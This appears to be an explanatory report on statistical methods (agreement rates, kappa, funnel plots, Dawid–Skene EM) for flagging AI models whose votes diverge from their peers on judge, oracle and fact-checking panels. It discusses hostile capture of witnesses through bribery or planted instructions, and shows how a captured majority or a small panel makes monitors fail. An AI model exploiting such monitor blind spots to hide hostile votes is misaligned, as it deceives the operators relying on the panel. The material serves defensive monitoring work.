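# Anomaly detection for AI witnesses: flagging models whose votes diverge from their peers

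## What an AI witness is and what a flag says

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics that looks for observations out of line with the rest of a data set, such as a card payment unlike a customer's other payments or a thermometer that reads ten degrees above nearby thermometers. Operators of AI systems can apply the same idea to groups of models. When several models answer the same series of questions, a simple statistical rule will pick out a model that keeps answering differently from the others. It is harder to decide what to conclude about that model, which may be incompetent, under someone else's control, or the only one that read the questions correctly.

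An AI witness is an AI model whose vote on a question counts as evidence about the answer. Witnesses that vote on the same questions form a panel, and each question is an item. The phrase "AI witness" has no settled technical meaning, and researchers who run Turing tests use it for the machine under questioning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had an interrogator chat for five minutes with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI, and then decide which was the human. Unlike a panel witness, which gives evidence about a claim, a piece of work or an event, that kind of AI witness gives evidence only about itself, and the evidence is false because its task is to pass for a person. Most research on panels calls the members judges, validators, annotators or agents.

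### Where models vote and the votes decide something

Language models now grade a good deal of what other language models produce. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function, R = P(X, C). The model P takes a set of samples X and a context C (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a choice. A judge panel runs several of these functions on the same samples. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) took the six models that were best at writing database queries, out of 15 open models, and had them vote "correct" or "incorrect" on 492 queries. They also ran every query on ten test databases, so they knew which votes were right. The six differed widely as single judges. Some passed nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

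In the second setting, votes determine payouts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when a condition holds. It can't access the outside world directly, so it relies on an oracle to tell it, for example, who won an election. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the existing options as fast automation, which handles prices and sports scores well, and slow human arbitration for everything ambiguous. An AI oracle uses a language model as a middle option. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), published by the oracle company Chainlink, tested GPT-4o alone on 1,660 bets from the prediction market Polymarket. The model matched the recorded outcome in 89.3% of all bets, 99.7% of sports bets and 84.3% of political bets. Kota compared panels of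 three models, and GenLayer, a blockchain project, has built panels into its contracts. Validators running different models vote on each outcome, the majority decides, and anyone who objects can appeal to a new, larger set of validators.

Fact-checking panels receive a claim with some evidence and vote on whether the evidence supports it. The votes can all come from one model. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, asked one model five times about each of 300 claims, shuffling the evidence passages each time, and took the majority verdict. The majority was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. The gain is small, but the experiment also shows that verdicts can change when only the order of the passages does, and any detector has to tolerate that noise. Panels of different models disagree far more. Pavlíček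 and colleagues cite a courtroom-style procedure in which three judges from different model families disagreed on about half of the claims.

How much harm one bad witness can do depends on how the operator counts votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), two of three judges settle the verdict, and if no two agree the result is "undefined". Ullah and Serwadda's committees accept a query only when every member approves, so any member can block one. The claim checker in *EdgeJury* (2026) marks a claim "contradicted" if a single candidate answer contradicts it, however many others support it. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* presents majority rule as a protection, on the grounds that the other validators will outvote a compromised or flawed one. That holds when the honest validators agree, but if they are split almost evenly, one bad vote can decide the result.

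### The vote matrix

Every method that compares votes starts from a vote matrix, which has one row per witness and one column per item. Here is an invented example with seven witnesses and five yes/no items.

| Witness | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Matches with peer majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 4 of 4 |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 4 of 4 |
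| C | yes | no | yes | no | no | 4 of 5 |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| F | yes | no | yes | no | no | 4 of 5 |
| G | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 of 5 |

The last column is based on the peer majority, which is the answer most of the other witnesses gave on an item. Including a witness's own vote would give it credit for agreeing with itself. On item 4, the full panel votes yes by four to three, but without A the other six split three to three. A has no peer majority on that item, so the item is excluded from A's count. The same applies to B, D and E. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, similarly compares each of its three annotators with the other two, and only on scenarios where those two agree.

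The comparison is most informative when the votes are blind, meaning that each witness votes before seeing any other witness's vote or reasons. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three GPT-5.5 agents first check a claim independently, then read each other's arguments and may revise their verdicts. Agreement in the first round comes from three separate readings of the evidence, whereas agreement in the second may be imitation. Where money is at stake, operators use cryptography to keep votes blind. GenLayer's validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them only afterwards. UMA, which settles disputed Polymarket bets by a vote of human token holders, uses a similar commit-and-reveal scheme, according to Kota.

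Now suppose the operator's rule is to flag any witness that matches the peer majority on fewer than half of its counted items. The rule flags G. A flag is the detector's statement that a witness is unusual, and it goes no further than that. It is not yet a finding that G is wrong, and still less that G is hostile. If G turns out to be neither faulty nor hostile, the operator has a false flag. (Five items are far too few to act on in any case.)

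### Four causes of divergence

Suppose G keeps up this record over 500 items. The most ordinary explanation is that G is worse at the task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) measured both agreement and accuracy for four models reading the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority label tracked true accuracy almost perfectly (r = 0.998). GPT in its fast mode agreed with the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while the figures for Gemini in its fast mode were 44.2% and 43.0%. The correlation rests on only eight points, and the majority included each model's own answers, which raises its agreement a little. Low agreement is a good sign of low skill on tasks like this one, where each item has one right answer and no room for interpretation.

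Many questions leave room for reasonable disagreement. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* describes a bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a cease-fire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted, others argued that under the rules it did not, and the question went to UMA's human voters. A panel of models given the same contract could split the same way without either side malfunctioning. UMA also fines those who vote with the minority, which treats every such split as the minority's error. But a witness may also diverge because it is right and knows something its peers do not.

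A model can also look divergent because it declines to give a verdict more often than its peers. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters was right on 156 claims, against 186 for its 9-billion-parameter sibling, largely because it answered "not enough information" far more often. It was no more accurate when it did decide, so its caution didn't help. An older and much larger comparison, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), ran five models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o returned no verdict on 43% of them, the highest share of the five, but it also had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, so the best of the five witnesses would have looked odd. (That accuracy can only refer to the claims it decided, since at most 57% of all claims could have had a right verdict.) Sometimes the operator's prompt causes the difference. The three agents in *More Debate, Same Evidence*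 run on one model, but the prompt tells one of them to look for contradictions and unsupported details and another to accept paraphrase and direct inference. If a detector flagged the first agent for rejecting more claims, the flag would reflect its instructions.

Technical changes are a third cause. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone. A changed system prompt or a document cut off halfway can also change how a witness votes. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, in which the AI company Gensyn describes its own product, notes that the same model can give different outputs from the same inputs on different machines, and that a user ordinarily has no proof of which model produced a result. Gensyn sells a remedy for both problems, so it has an interest in stressing them.

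A witness may also be under hostile control, meaning that someone who gains from a wrong verdict operates it, bribes its operator or plants instructions in the material it reads. Al Masoud and colleagues list attacks on judges as one branch of the security literature on LLM judges. The human voters at UMA illustrate the motive. Mint reports a Wall Street Journal analysis in which at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one dispute in five at least one voter had money on the bet. UMA's overseeing foundation says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. A financial stake doesn't prove that a vote was dishonest, but the incentive would be the same if the voter were a model.

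G's row in the matrix can be identical in all four cases, so a rule that uses only votes cannot distinguish an attacker from a careful reader of contracts. Such a rule also misses errors when all seven witnesses make the same mistake, because their votes don't diverge. Vass and colleagues raise that worry about their own field, since models increasingly share training data.

### The honest majority assumption

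Comparing a witness with its peers uses the peers' votes as a proxy for the truth. This depends on the honest majority assumption that most witnesses try to answer correctly and are right more often than chance.

The votes themselves cannot confirm it. Swapping yes and no throughout the table above would not change which witnesses agree, and G would still match its peers once in five. If the right answers were swapped too, each witness would be exactly as accurate as before. The pattern of agreement therefore cannot show which answers are right. With the votes as printed, if the right answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, then A and B have all five right and G has one. If every right answer is the reverse, A and B have none right and G has four. The operator would see the same table in both cases and would flag G in both, even though G is the best witness in the second.

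The same point holds for any number of items. Let one witness be right with probability p and another with probability q, and let their mistakes be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong on a yes/no item, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two witnesses that answer yes/no items independently, each right 80% of the time, agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Two that are each right 20% of the time also agree with probability 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. More items would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate but can't show which pair produced it.

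Under this assumption, even a small group of peers is useful. GenLayer's documentation relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority votes among independent voters who are each right more often than wrong. Seven independent witnesses that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority on 96.7% of items. If each is right only 20% of the time, the majority is correct on 3.3% of items, and the detector flags witnesses that disagree with the wrong majority. These figures depend heavily on independence, and real models are not fully independent.

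The assumption can fail through incompetence, on a class of items that most models get wrong, or through capture. The risk of capture depends less on how many witnesses are on the panel than on how many parties control them. Mint reports that in most UMA disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. If one owner controlled four of seven witnesses, they would form a majority, and the three honest witnesses would look like the anomaly. Detecting this kind of reversal takes information from outside the vote matrix. Ullah and Serwadda had that information because they could run the queries. An operator who knows the right answers to even a modest number of items can check whether the majority or the minority is right.

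### Three signals

Methods for flagging a witness draw on three signals. One is vote distribution, which is how a witness's votes spread over the possible answers and how often they match its peers' votes. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tested candidate models for a debate jury and found that some consistently favoured the proposition and others the opposition. Counting votes is enough to show such a lean, but the test covered only six debates, so the evidence was weak.

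Measuring change over time means comparing a witness with its own past. A model that was always weak agrees with its peers at a low but steady rate, whereas a silent update should change that rate abruptly at a particular date. An attacker who takes over a witness partway through the record may also cause an abrupt change.

The third signal is reasoning, the explanation a witness gives with its vote. It can distinguish between witnesses that voted the same way. On the cease-fire bet, a witness that voted no and cited Hezbollah's absence from the agreement interpreted the bet differently, while one that voted no and cited a document that does not exist made an error. But stated reasons are weaker evidence than they appear. Pavlíček and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model's explanation left out what had determined its answer.

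## Comparing one witness's votes with those of its peers

Suppose the invented panel of seven witnesses, A to G, then votes blind on 400 yes/no items. Witnesses A to F each match the peer majority on about 85% of the items. G matches it on 316, or 79%. Whether this six-point gap justifies a flag depends on the number of items and, even more, on how much honest witnesses normally differ.

### Answer shares

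The cheapest check ignores the individual items and counts answers:

share of an answer = items on which the witness gives that answer / items on which it votes.

Suppose the peers vote yes on 60% of the items. A witness's share of yes votes on 400 items will vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points, so a witness that votes yes on 67% is 2.9 standard errors above its peers. This check detects a lean towards one answer. It also works when witnesses vote on different items, provided the operator draws the items at random from the same pool.

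Comparing shares of yes votes can miss G completely. G's 84 mismatches might be 42 no votes against a yes majority and 42 yes votes against a no majority. Its share of yes votes would then be exactly 60%, the same as its peers'.

A difference in shares does show that some errors were made, even when nobody knows which witness is right. If one witness says yes on 280 items and another on 160, they disagree on at least 120, and one of them is wrong on each of those. At least one of the two has therefore made 60 or more errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic in an alarm. The operator sets a minimum accuracy, and a program goes through every possible make-up of the answer key. It raises the alarm only if no key would let all the judges reach the minimum. The alarm can't be false as long as the items have right answers, but it doesn't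 identify the bad judge, and judges that agree never trigger it.

The paper's one worked example reaches the wrong conclusion. It compares GPT-4 with a group of human graders on 25 items with three possible answers, and concludes that at least one of the two must be less than 50% accurate on some answer. But by the paper's own counts, if the humans were right on all 25 items, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3 items for the three answers. Both would then be above 50% on every answer, so the alarm should not have gone off.

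### Agreement with the peer majority

Comparing votes item by item catches what the shares hide:

agreement = items on which the witness gives the peer majority's answer / items with a peer majority.

For G this is 316/400 = 79%. The measure is easy to explain, but it is misleading when one answer dominates. Suppose the peer majority is yes on 360 of the 400 items and honest witnesses match it 85% of the time. A broken witness that votes yes on every item matches it 90% of the time and gets the highest score on the panel.

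### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for this. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses language-model judges to confirm failures in other models, gives the standard formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if two judges voted independently, each keeping its own shares of yes and no votes. In the original example, G and the peer majority both vote yes on 60% of items, so P_e = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. G's kappa is (0.79 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a typical peer. The witness that always votes yes has a kappa of zero, because independent voting with the same shares would also produce its 90% agreement.

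Correcting for chance agreement can give an honest witness a low kappa when votes are lopsided. On the items where yes dominates, an honest witness that matches the majority 85% of the time and says yes 90% of the time has P_e = 0.82 and a kappa of 0.17. Statisticians have known about this "high agreement, low kappa" paradox since 1990, and it is very common with model judges, whose verdicts are often lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces kappa with raw agreement and two other measures, PABAK (2P_o − 1 for yes/no votes) and Gwet's AC1, which uses a different formula for chance agreement.

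Both alternatives measure something different from kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement always comes from a model of how raters would vote, and it cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated. On the lopsided items, AC1 gives the honest witness 0.82 and the witness that always says yes 0.89, so using AC1 for flagging would again rank the broken witness above the honest one.

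Within one panel, kappa often adds little. If a witness and its peers have the same answer shares, P_e is the same for all of them, and kappa only rescales agreement. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) computed both kappa and plain correlation for every pair of judges in two model panels, and the two measures never differed by more than 0.03. It seems safest to look at agreement and answer shares together, and to distrust any fixed rule, such as "flag below κ = 0.6", carried over from another set of items.

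### Testing the gap

To decide whether G's 79% could be bad luck, take the peers' rate p = 0.85 as the norm and compute

z = (agreement − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 400, the standard error is 1.8 points, and z = −6/1.8, or about −3.4. A single test at the usual 5% level flags anything beyond ±1.96. But the operator tests all seven witnesses, and seven independent tests at that level would raise at least one false flag 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about ±2.7. G's z-score is still beyond it, so the test flags G.

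With 100 items the standard error doubles to 3.6 points, z is about −1.7, and the same witness, still at 79%, is not flagged. With 400 items, a witness whose true rate is 79% would be flagged only about 72% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes roughly 470 items. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is about 120 items for a witness 12 points below its peers and about 1,800 for one 3 points below.

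### Why this test flags too readily

The formula assumes that every honest witness has the same true agreement rate, so that only luck separates them. Models of different sizes from different companies will hardly ever satisfy that. Suppose the true rates of honest witnesses vary around 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. An honest witness's observed rate then varies for two reasons, and the variances add up:

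z = −6 / √(1.8² + 3²) = −6 / 3.5 ≈ −1.7.

G no longer stands out, even with 400 items. Collecting more data makes the original test worse, because ordinary differences between honest witnesses become statistically significant in a larger sample.

| Items | z for G, luck only | z for G, with a 3-point spread | Honest witnesses that the luck-only test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.7 | −1.3 | 4% |
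| 400 | −3.4 | −1.7 | 17% |
| 4,000 | −10.6 | −2.0 | 62% |

The test should flag 0.7% of honest witnesses, but it flags most of them when their real spread has a standard deviation of 3 points and each answers 4,000 items. The corrected z for G never goes beyond −2.0, however many items G answers, because G is six points below the norm, which is only two standard deviations.

Statisticians faced the same problem when comparing hospitals' death rates, and their methods apply directly here. A funnel plot shows each hospital's death rate against its number of patients, with a horizontal line at the target rate and control limits that narrow as the number of patients grows. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling* describes the usual limits, which a normal hospital would cross by chance 5% or 0.2% of the time. When far more hospitals than that fall outside the limits, the data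 are "overdispersed", meaning that the hospitals differ by more than chance would explain.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, worked through an example with 41 heart-surgery hospitals in England and Wales and about 97,000 operations. The variance in the hospitals' results was 4.39 times what chance alone would produce. Without a correction, several hospitals fell outside the limits. After they multiplied the chance variance by that factor, one hospital stood out as worse than expected and one as better.

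The alternative is a random-effects model, which treats the true rates as draws from a distribution. In its simplest form, the observed rate of unit i follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_i² + τ², where σ_i² is the variance due to chance and τ² is the acceptable variance between units. The corrected z for G above comes from this model with τ = 3 points. Pavlou and colleagues prefer it when units clearly differ. The choice of method still mattered in their data. The corrected funnel plot and two random-effects models together flagged three hospitals as outliers, but only one was flagged by all three methods.

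### Estimating the spread from a small panel

They had 41 hospitals, whereas G has only six peers, and a standard deviation estimated from six values is very imprecise. If the observed rates of A to F have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.2 to 8.6. G's z is −2.8 at the lower end, where the operator flags it, and −0.7 at the upper end, where it looks typical. A test that allows for this uncertainty (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, again with the Bonferroni correction) would flag G only if its rate were about 68%, some 16.5 points below its peers.

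Including the suspect witness in the calculation is worse still. Pavlou and colleagues warn that an extreme unit inflates the estimated spread and so masks itself. In a panel of seven, no witness can be more than 2.27 sample standard deviations from the panel's mean, so a threshold of 2.7 would never flag any of them.

For hospitals, the remedies include estimates that give less weight to extreme units, a Bayesian prior based on expert knowledge, and a value of τ fixed from historical data and published before the analysis. The fixed value seems the most practical for a small panel. An operator who has run thirty models on similar items over the past year knows more about the normal spread than they could learn from six current peers.

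Wider limits also leave more witnesses unflagged. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found that real, systematic differences may remain among Dutch intensive care units inside the widened limits. An unflagged witness is therefore not necessarily as good as its peers. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats widening the limits statistically as a last resort, after the analyst has looked for a missing variable that explains the spread.

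### Grouping items by difficulty and subject

For a panel, the obvious missing variables are the difficulty and subject of the items. Suppose 300 of the 400 items are easy and 100 are hard. The operator should classify them without using G's votes, because otherwise G's own dissent will make items look hard. The peers match the majority on 95% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones, an average of 85% across all 400. G matches it on 93% and 37%. G's z is −1.6 on the easy items and −3.6 on the hard ones, so nearly all of the signal comes from the hard items, which are a quarter of the data.

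That makes the flag more specific but harder to interpret. When the peers barely agree on an item, their majority is a weak guide to the truth, so a vote against it is weak evidence of error.

High overall agreement can hide divergence on contested items. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 29 graders, 26 of them language models, on Thai bar-exam essays. All 29 fell within the human graders' range on the 12 uncontested items, but the human examiners split into two camps on the other three. Two models appeared to side with one examiner because their scores correlated highly with that examiner's over all 15 items. The uncontested items had produced that correlation, and on the contested items the two models scored between the camps.

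A model's accuracy relative to its peers can also depend on the subject. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models as judges of regulatory compliance on 49 cases with an annotated answer key. Gemma and Qwen had almost the same overall accuracy, at 65.8% and 65.3%. But on questions about prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions meant to take over a model, Gemma was right 75.0% of the time and Qwen 41.7%. Mistral was the least accurate overall, at 51.5%, but scored 72.2% on prompt injection. With about ten cases per subject, Dussert puts the margins of error at 15 points either way, and closer to 30 after accounting for several questions being about the same case.

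Grouping is essential when witnesses vote on different items. Suppose G had received 200 easy items and 200 hard ones. A typical peer would match the majority on 0.95 × 200 + 0.55 × 200 = 300 of them, or 75%. G's 316 matches would then be 16 more than expected. Analysts comparing hospitals make the same adjustment for surgeons who treat sicker patients, by dividing observed deaths by the number a risk model predicts.

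### Paired tests

When two witnesses vote on the same items, their difference is easier to measure, because hard items pull both down together. McNemar's test uses only the items on which their results differ. To compare G with C, take the majority of the other five witnesses as the reference, so that neither G's nor C's vote counts towards it. Say C matches that majority on 340 items and G on 316. Both miss it on 40 items, only G misses it on 44, and only C misses it on 20. The test statistic is

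z = (44 − 20) / √(44 + 20) = 3.0.

An unpaired comparison of 85% with 79% would give only 2.2, because it counts the 40 shared misses as noise.

A significant result shows that G and C differ, which isn't enough for a flag. With a 3-point spread, the true rates of two randomly chosen honest witnesses differ by six points or more about 16% of the time. The operator can't estimate that spread from a single paired comparison, so they still need the random-effects model or something like it.

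Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the paired idea to the related question of whether a model can replace human annotators. They leave out one human at a time and score that person and the model on how well they agree with the remaining humans on each item. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the model does at least as well as the person, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the humans. They ask for at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tried the procedure with 288 annotators who had rated only ten pairs each, and found that the individual tests had too little statistical power for the win rate to be informative.

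### False-discovery control

Every grouping multiplies the number of tests. Seven witnesses on five subjects make 35 tests, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 2.7 to 3.2. Sixty witnesses on five subjects make 300 tests and raise the threshold to about 3.8, so G's −3.4 is no longer flagged. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false flag. Pavlou and colleagues consider this too strict for hundreds of units because it leaves too little power to find the real outliers.

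False-discovery control instead limits the expected proportion of flags that are false. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and flags the first i results. With 300 tests, this flags G if at least four other results are as extreme. With one deviant among seven witnesses, it has no advantage over Bonferroni because both set the same limit for the smallest p-value.

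A panel's tests also depend on one another, because each witness's votes help to form the majority against which the operator measures the others. Calderon and colleagues have the same problem with their left-out humans and use the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which is valid under any dependence. For seven witnesses it divides the limits by a further 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 = 2.6, which puts the threshold for a lone deviant at about 3.0. (None of these procedures gives the chance that one particular flag is correct, which also depends on how common bad witnesses are.)

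### Monitors for language-model judges

Netflix runs a check of this kind on its live LLM judges, with human raters as the peers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that approve or reject short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. Each week at least three raters label about 300 of the texts, and the majority label is treated as correct. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of three metrics. Raters disagree more on hard texts, so the limit loosens when the texts are harder. Newly added titles get a separate check.

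No alert went off during a five-week test on tens of millions of members. This is weak evidence about how well the monitor works, because Kong and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and did not add a faulty judge to test whether the monitor would detect it. The small-panel problem also applies. If only three raters supply the mean and standard deviation, a judge exactly as good as they are would fall below the band about 11% of the time on each metric, rather than the 2.3% that "two standard deviations" suggests. The comparison also favors the raters, because their own labels help form the majority. The weekly human review found problems that the agreement scores would not have shown, such as failures concentrated in stand-up comedy.

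The same weakness affects *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a one-off comparison by the chip maker NVIDIA of 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 items. *Judge's Verdict* called a model "human-like" if its average kappa with the humans was within one standard deviation of the mean of the three kappas between pairs of humans. Of the models that also correlated well with the human scores, 23 qualified. A cut-off of 0.5 standard deviations would have admitted 12, and one of 1.96 would have admitted 33. Four models agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with one another. The paper labelled them "super-consistent", which might mean greater reliability or a simplified reading of the task. At a cut-off of 1.5, all four fell within the normal range. The standard deviation is estimated from only three kappas, so there is little basis for preferring one of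 these cut-offs to another.

Dussert's open-source monitor, GOVLLM, uses fixed limits. It counts a judge as reliable if it agrees with the answer key at least 70% of the time, and it automatically suspends a text-generating model whose compliance score drops below a set level. The best judge, Microsoft's phi4-mini, averaged 73.2% over two orderings of the questions. With a third ordering, it fell to 69.1%, below the limit, even though the model and cases were the same. Dussert has not yet tested the automatic suspension on production data, so its error rates are unknown.

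## Estimating who is reliable without knowing the right answers

A peer majority counts every peer's vote equally, even if some peers are barely better than chance. An operator who knew each witness's accuracy could weight the votes to get closer to the right answers, and one who knew the right answers could measure each witness's accuracy. Usually the operator knows neither. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate both at once from the votes alone. The paper addresses errors in patient records, where often nobody can look up the true value.

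### The Dawid–Skene model

In the model, each item has one right answer, which nobody observes, and each witness has a table of error rates. For yes/no items, two numbers determine the table. Sensitivity (α) is the probability that the witness votes yes when the right answer is yes, and specificity (β) is the probability that it votes no when the right answer is no. With K possible answers, the table has K rows and K columns. The model assumes that a witness has the same error rates on every item with the same right answer, and that witnesses make mistakes independently of one another.

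Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between two steps. It starts from a rough guess about the items, usually the share of yes votes on each. The M-step treats that guess as the truth and works out each witness's α and β, along with p, the share of items whose right answer is yes. The E-step treats those error rates as the truth and works out the probability that each item's right answer is yes:

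μ = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

Here a is the probability of the votes on that item if the right answer is yes, and b is the same probability if it is no. Because mistakes are independent, a and b are each a product with one factor per witness. The new probabilities go back into the M-step, and the procedure, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", repeats until the numbers settle.

One of its first uses was on a panel of human experts. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, asked ten anaesthetists to judge the fitness of 200 patients for surgery, then estimated each patient's "true" category together with the errors in the judgments.

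### One round by hand

The first vote matrix in this report, with seven witnesses and five items, is small enough to work through. The shares of yes votes on the five items are 6/7, 2/7, 6/7, 4/7 and 1/7, which add up to 19/7. Witness A voted yes on items 1, 3 and 4, whose shares add up to 16/7, so its sensitivity is 16/19, or 84%. The shares of no votes on the five items add up to 16/7. A voted no on items 2 and 5, whose shares of no votes add up to 11/7, so its specificity is 11/16, or 69%. Doing this for every witness completes the M-step.

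The E-step is easiest to follow as odds. Each vote multiplies the odds that the right answer is yes. A yes vote multiplies them by α/(1 − β), and a no vote by (1 − α)/β. On item 4, where the panel split four to three, the factors are:

| Witness | Sensitivity | Specificity | Vote on item 4 | Odds of yes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 69% | yes | 2.7 |
| B | 84% | 69% | yes | 2.7 |
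| C | 63% | 88% | no | 0.42 |
| D | 53% | 75% | yes | 2.1 |
| E | 95% | 38% | yes | 1.5 |
| F | 63% | 88% | no | 0.42 |
| G | 47% | 25% | no | 2.1 |

The odds of yes on item 4 start at 19 to 16 and end at about 10 to 1, so the probability rises from 57% to 91%. G's no vote contributes to that rise. Its estimated α and β add up to less than 1, which means that G tends to vote against the right answer, so its no vote counts as evidence for yes.

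After a second round, the probability of yes on item 4 is above 99.9%. A four-to-three split on one of five items doesn't justify such confidence. The model has to estimate 15 unknown numbers (two per witness, plus p) from only 35 votes, so each round puts too much weight on its own guesses. One remedy is to start with a prior belief about accuracy and let the votes move it gradually. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, do this in a simpler model with one accuracy per worker. If the prior has a mean of 60% and the weight of ten past answers, a witness that agrees with the consensus on three items out of four gets an estimated accuracy of 64% instead of 75%. In their tests, which used only simulated workers, estimates without a prior gave more variable results.

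### The spammer score

An operator who wants one number per witness can compute the spammer score from Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. For yes/no items it is

S = (α + β − 1)².

They define a spammer as an annotator whose labels are unrelated to the right answers. Such an annotator says yes equally often whether the right answer is yes or no, so α = 1 − β and the score is zero. This applies to a witness that votes at random and to one that always votes yes, which ranked first on the panel by raw agreement when yes was the dominant answer. A perfect witness scores 1, and one with α = β = 0.9 scores 0.64.

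A witness that reverses nine answers in ten also scores 0.64. Its α and β are both 0.1, so α + β − 1 is −0.8, and squaring removes the minus sign. Raykar and Yu accept this because their aim is to recover good labels, and EM can reverse a consistent liar's votes. But an operator looking for hostile witnesses can't use the score to tell them from reliable ones, and should look at α + β − 1 before it is squared. G's value after the first M-step is −0.28, close to a spammer's but on the hostile side.

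In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) use a different score with the same weakness. They fit a model to all the annotators and score each one by how well the others' labels predict theirs. They tested it on medical labels, including 75 mammograms that three doctors had read, and added artificial annotators that flipped the right answer with a set probability. The real annotators' scores stayed fairly constant as the number of artificial ones grew. But the artificial annotators' scores were symmetric around a flipping probability of 50%, so one that flipped 90% of its answers scored the same as one that flipped 10%.

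Raykar and Yu also build their score into the fitting. Their algorithm, SpEM, starts from a prior that pulls each annotator's α + β towards 1, and it estimates the strength of each annotator's pull from the data. It then drops the annotators who are pulled most strongly and re-estimates the answers from the rest. They report that SpEM was at least as accurate as earlier methods on simulated and real data while using considerably fewer annotators.

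### Three witnesses and three agreement rates

EM gives little sense of how votes alone can reveal accuracy. A simpler case shows the reason. Suppose the right answers are yes and no equally often, each witness has a single accuracy whichever answer is right, and mistakes are independent. Let witnesses 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂. Doubling their probability of agreement, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and subtracting 1 gives a product:

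q₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. A third witness brings the number of rates to three, with three accuracies to find, and the other two witnesses' accuracies cancel out:

(2p₁ − 1)² = q₁₂ × q₁₃ / q₂₃.

Suppose witnesses 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then q₁₂ = 0.48, q₁₃ = 0.16 and q₂₃ = 0.12, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64 and p₁ = 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for witness 2 and 60% for witness 3. Taking the negative square root instead would give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the honest majority assumption rules that solution out.

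The method needs a lot of data when some witnesses are weak, because it then divides by small numbers. With 400 items, the standard error of witness 1's estimated accuracy is roughly 8 percentage points. It would be 1.5 points with 400 audit items, whose right answers the operator knows and which the witness cannot tell from ordinary items. Matching that precision without known answers would take about 10,000 items.

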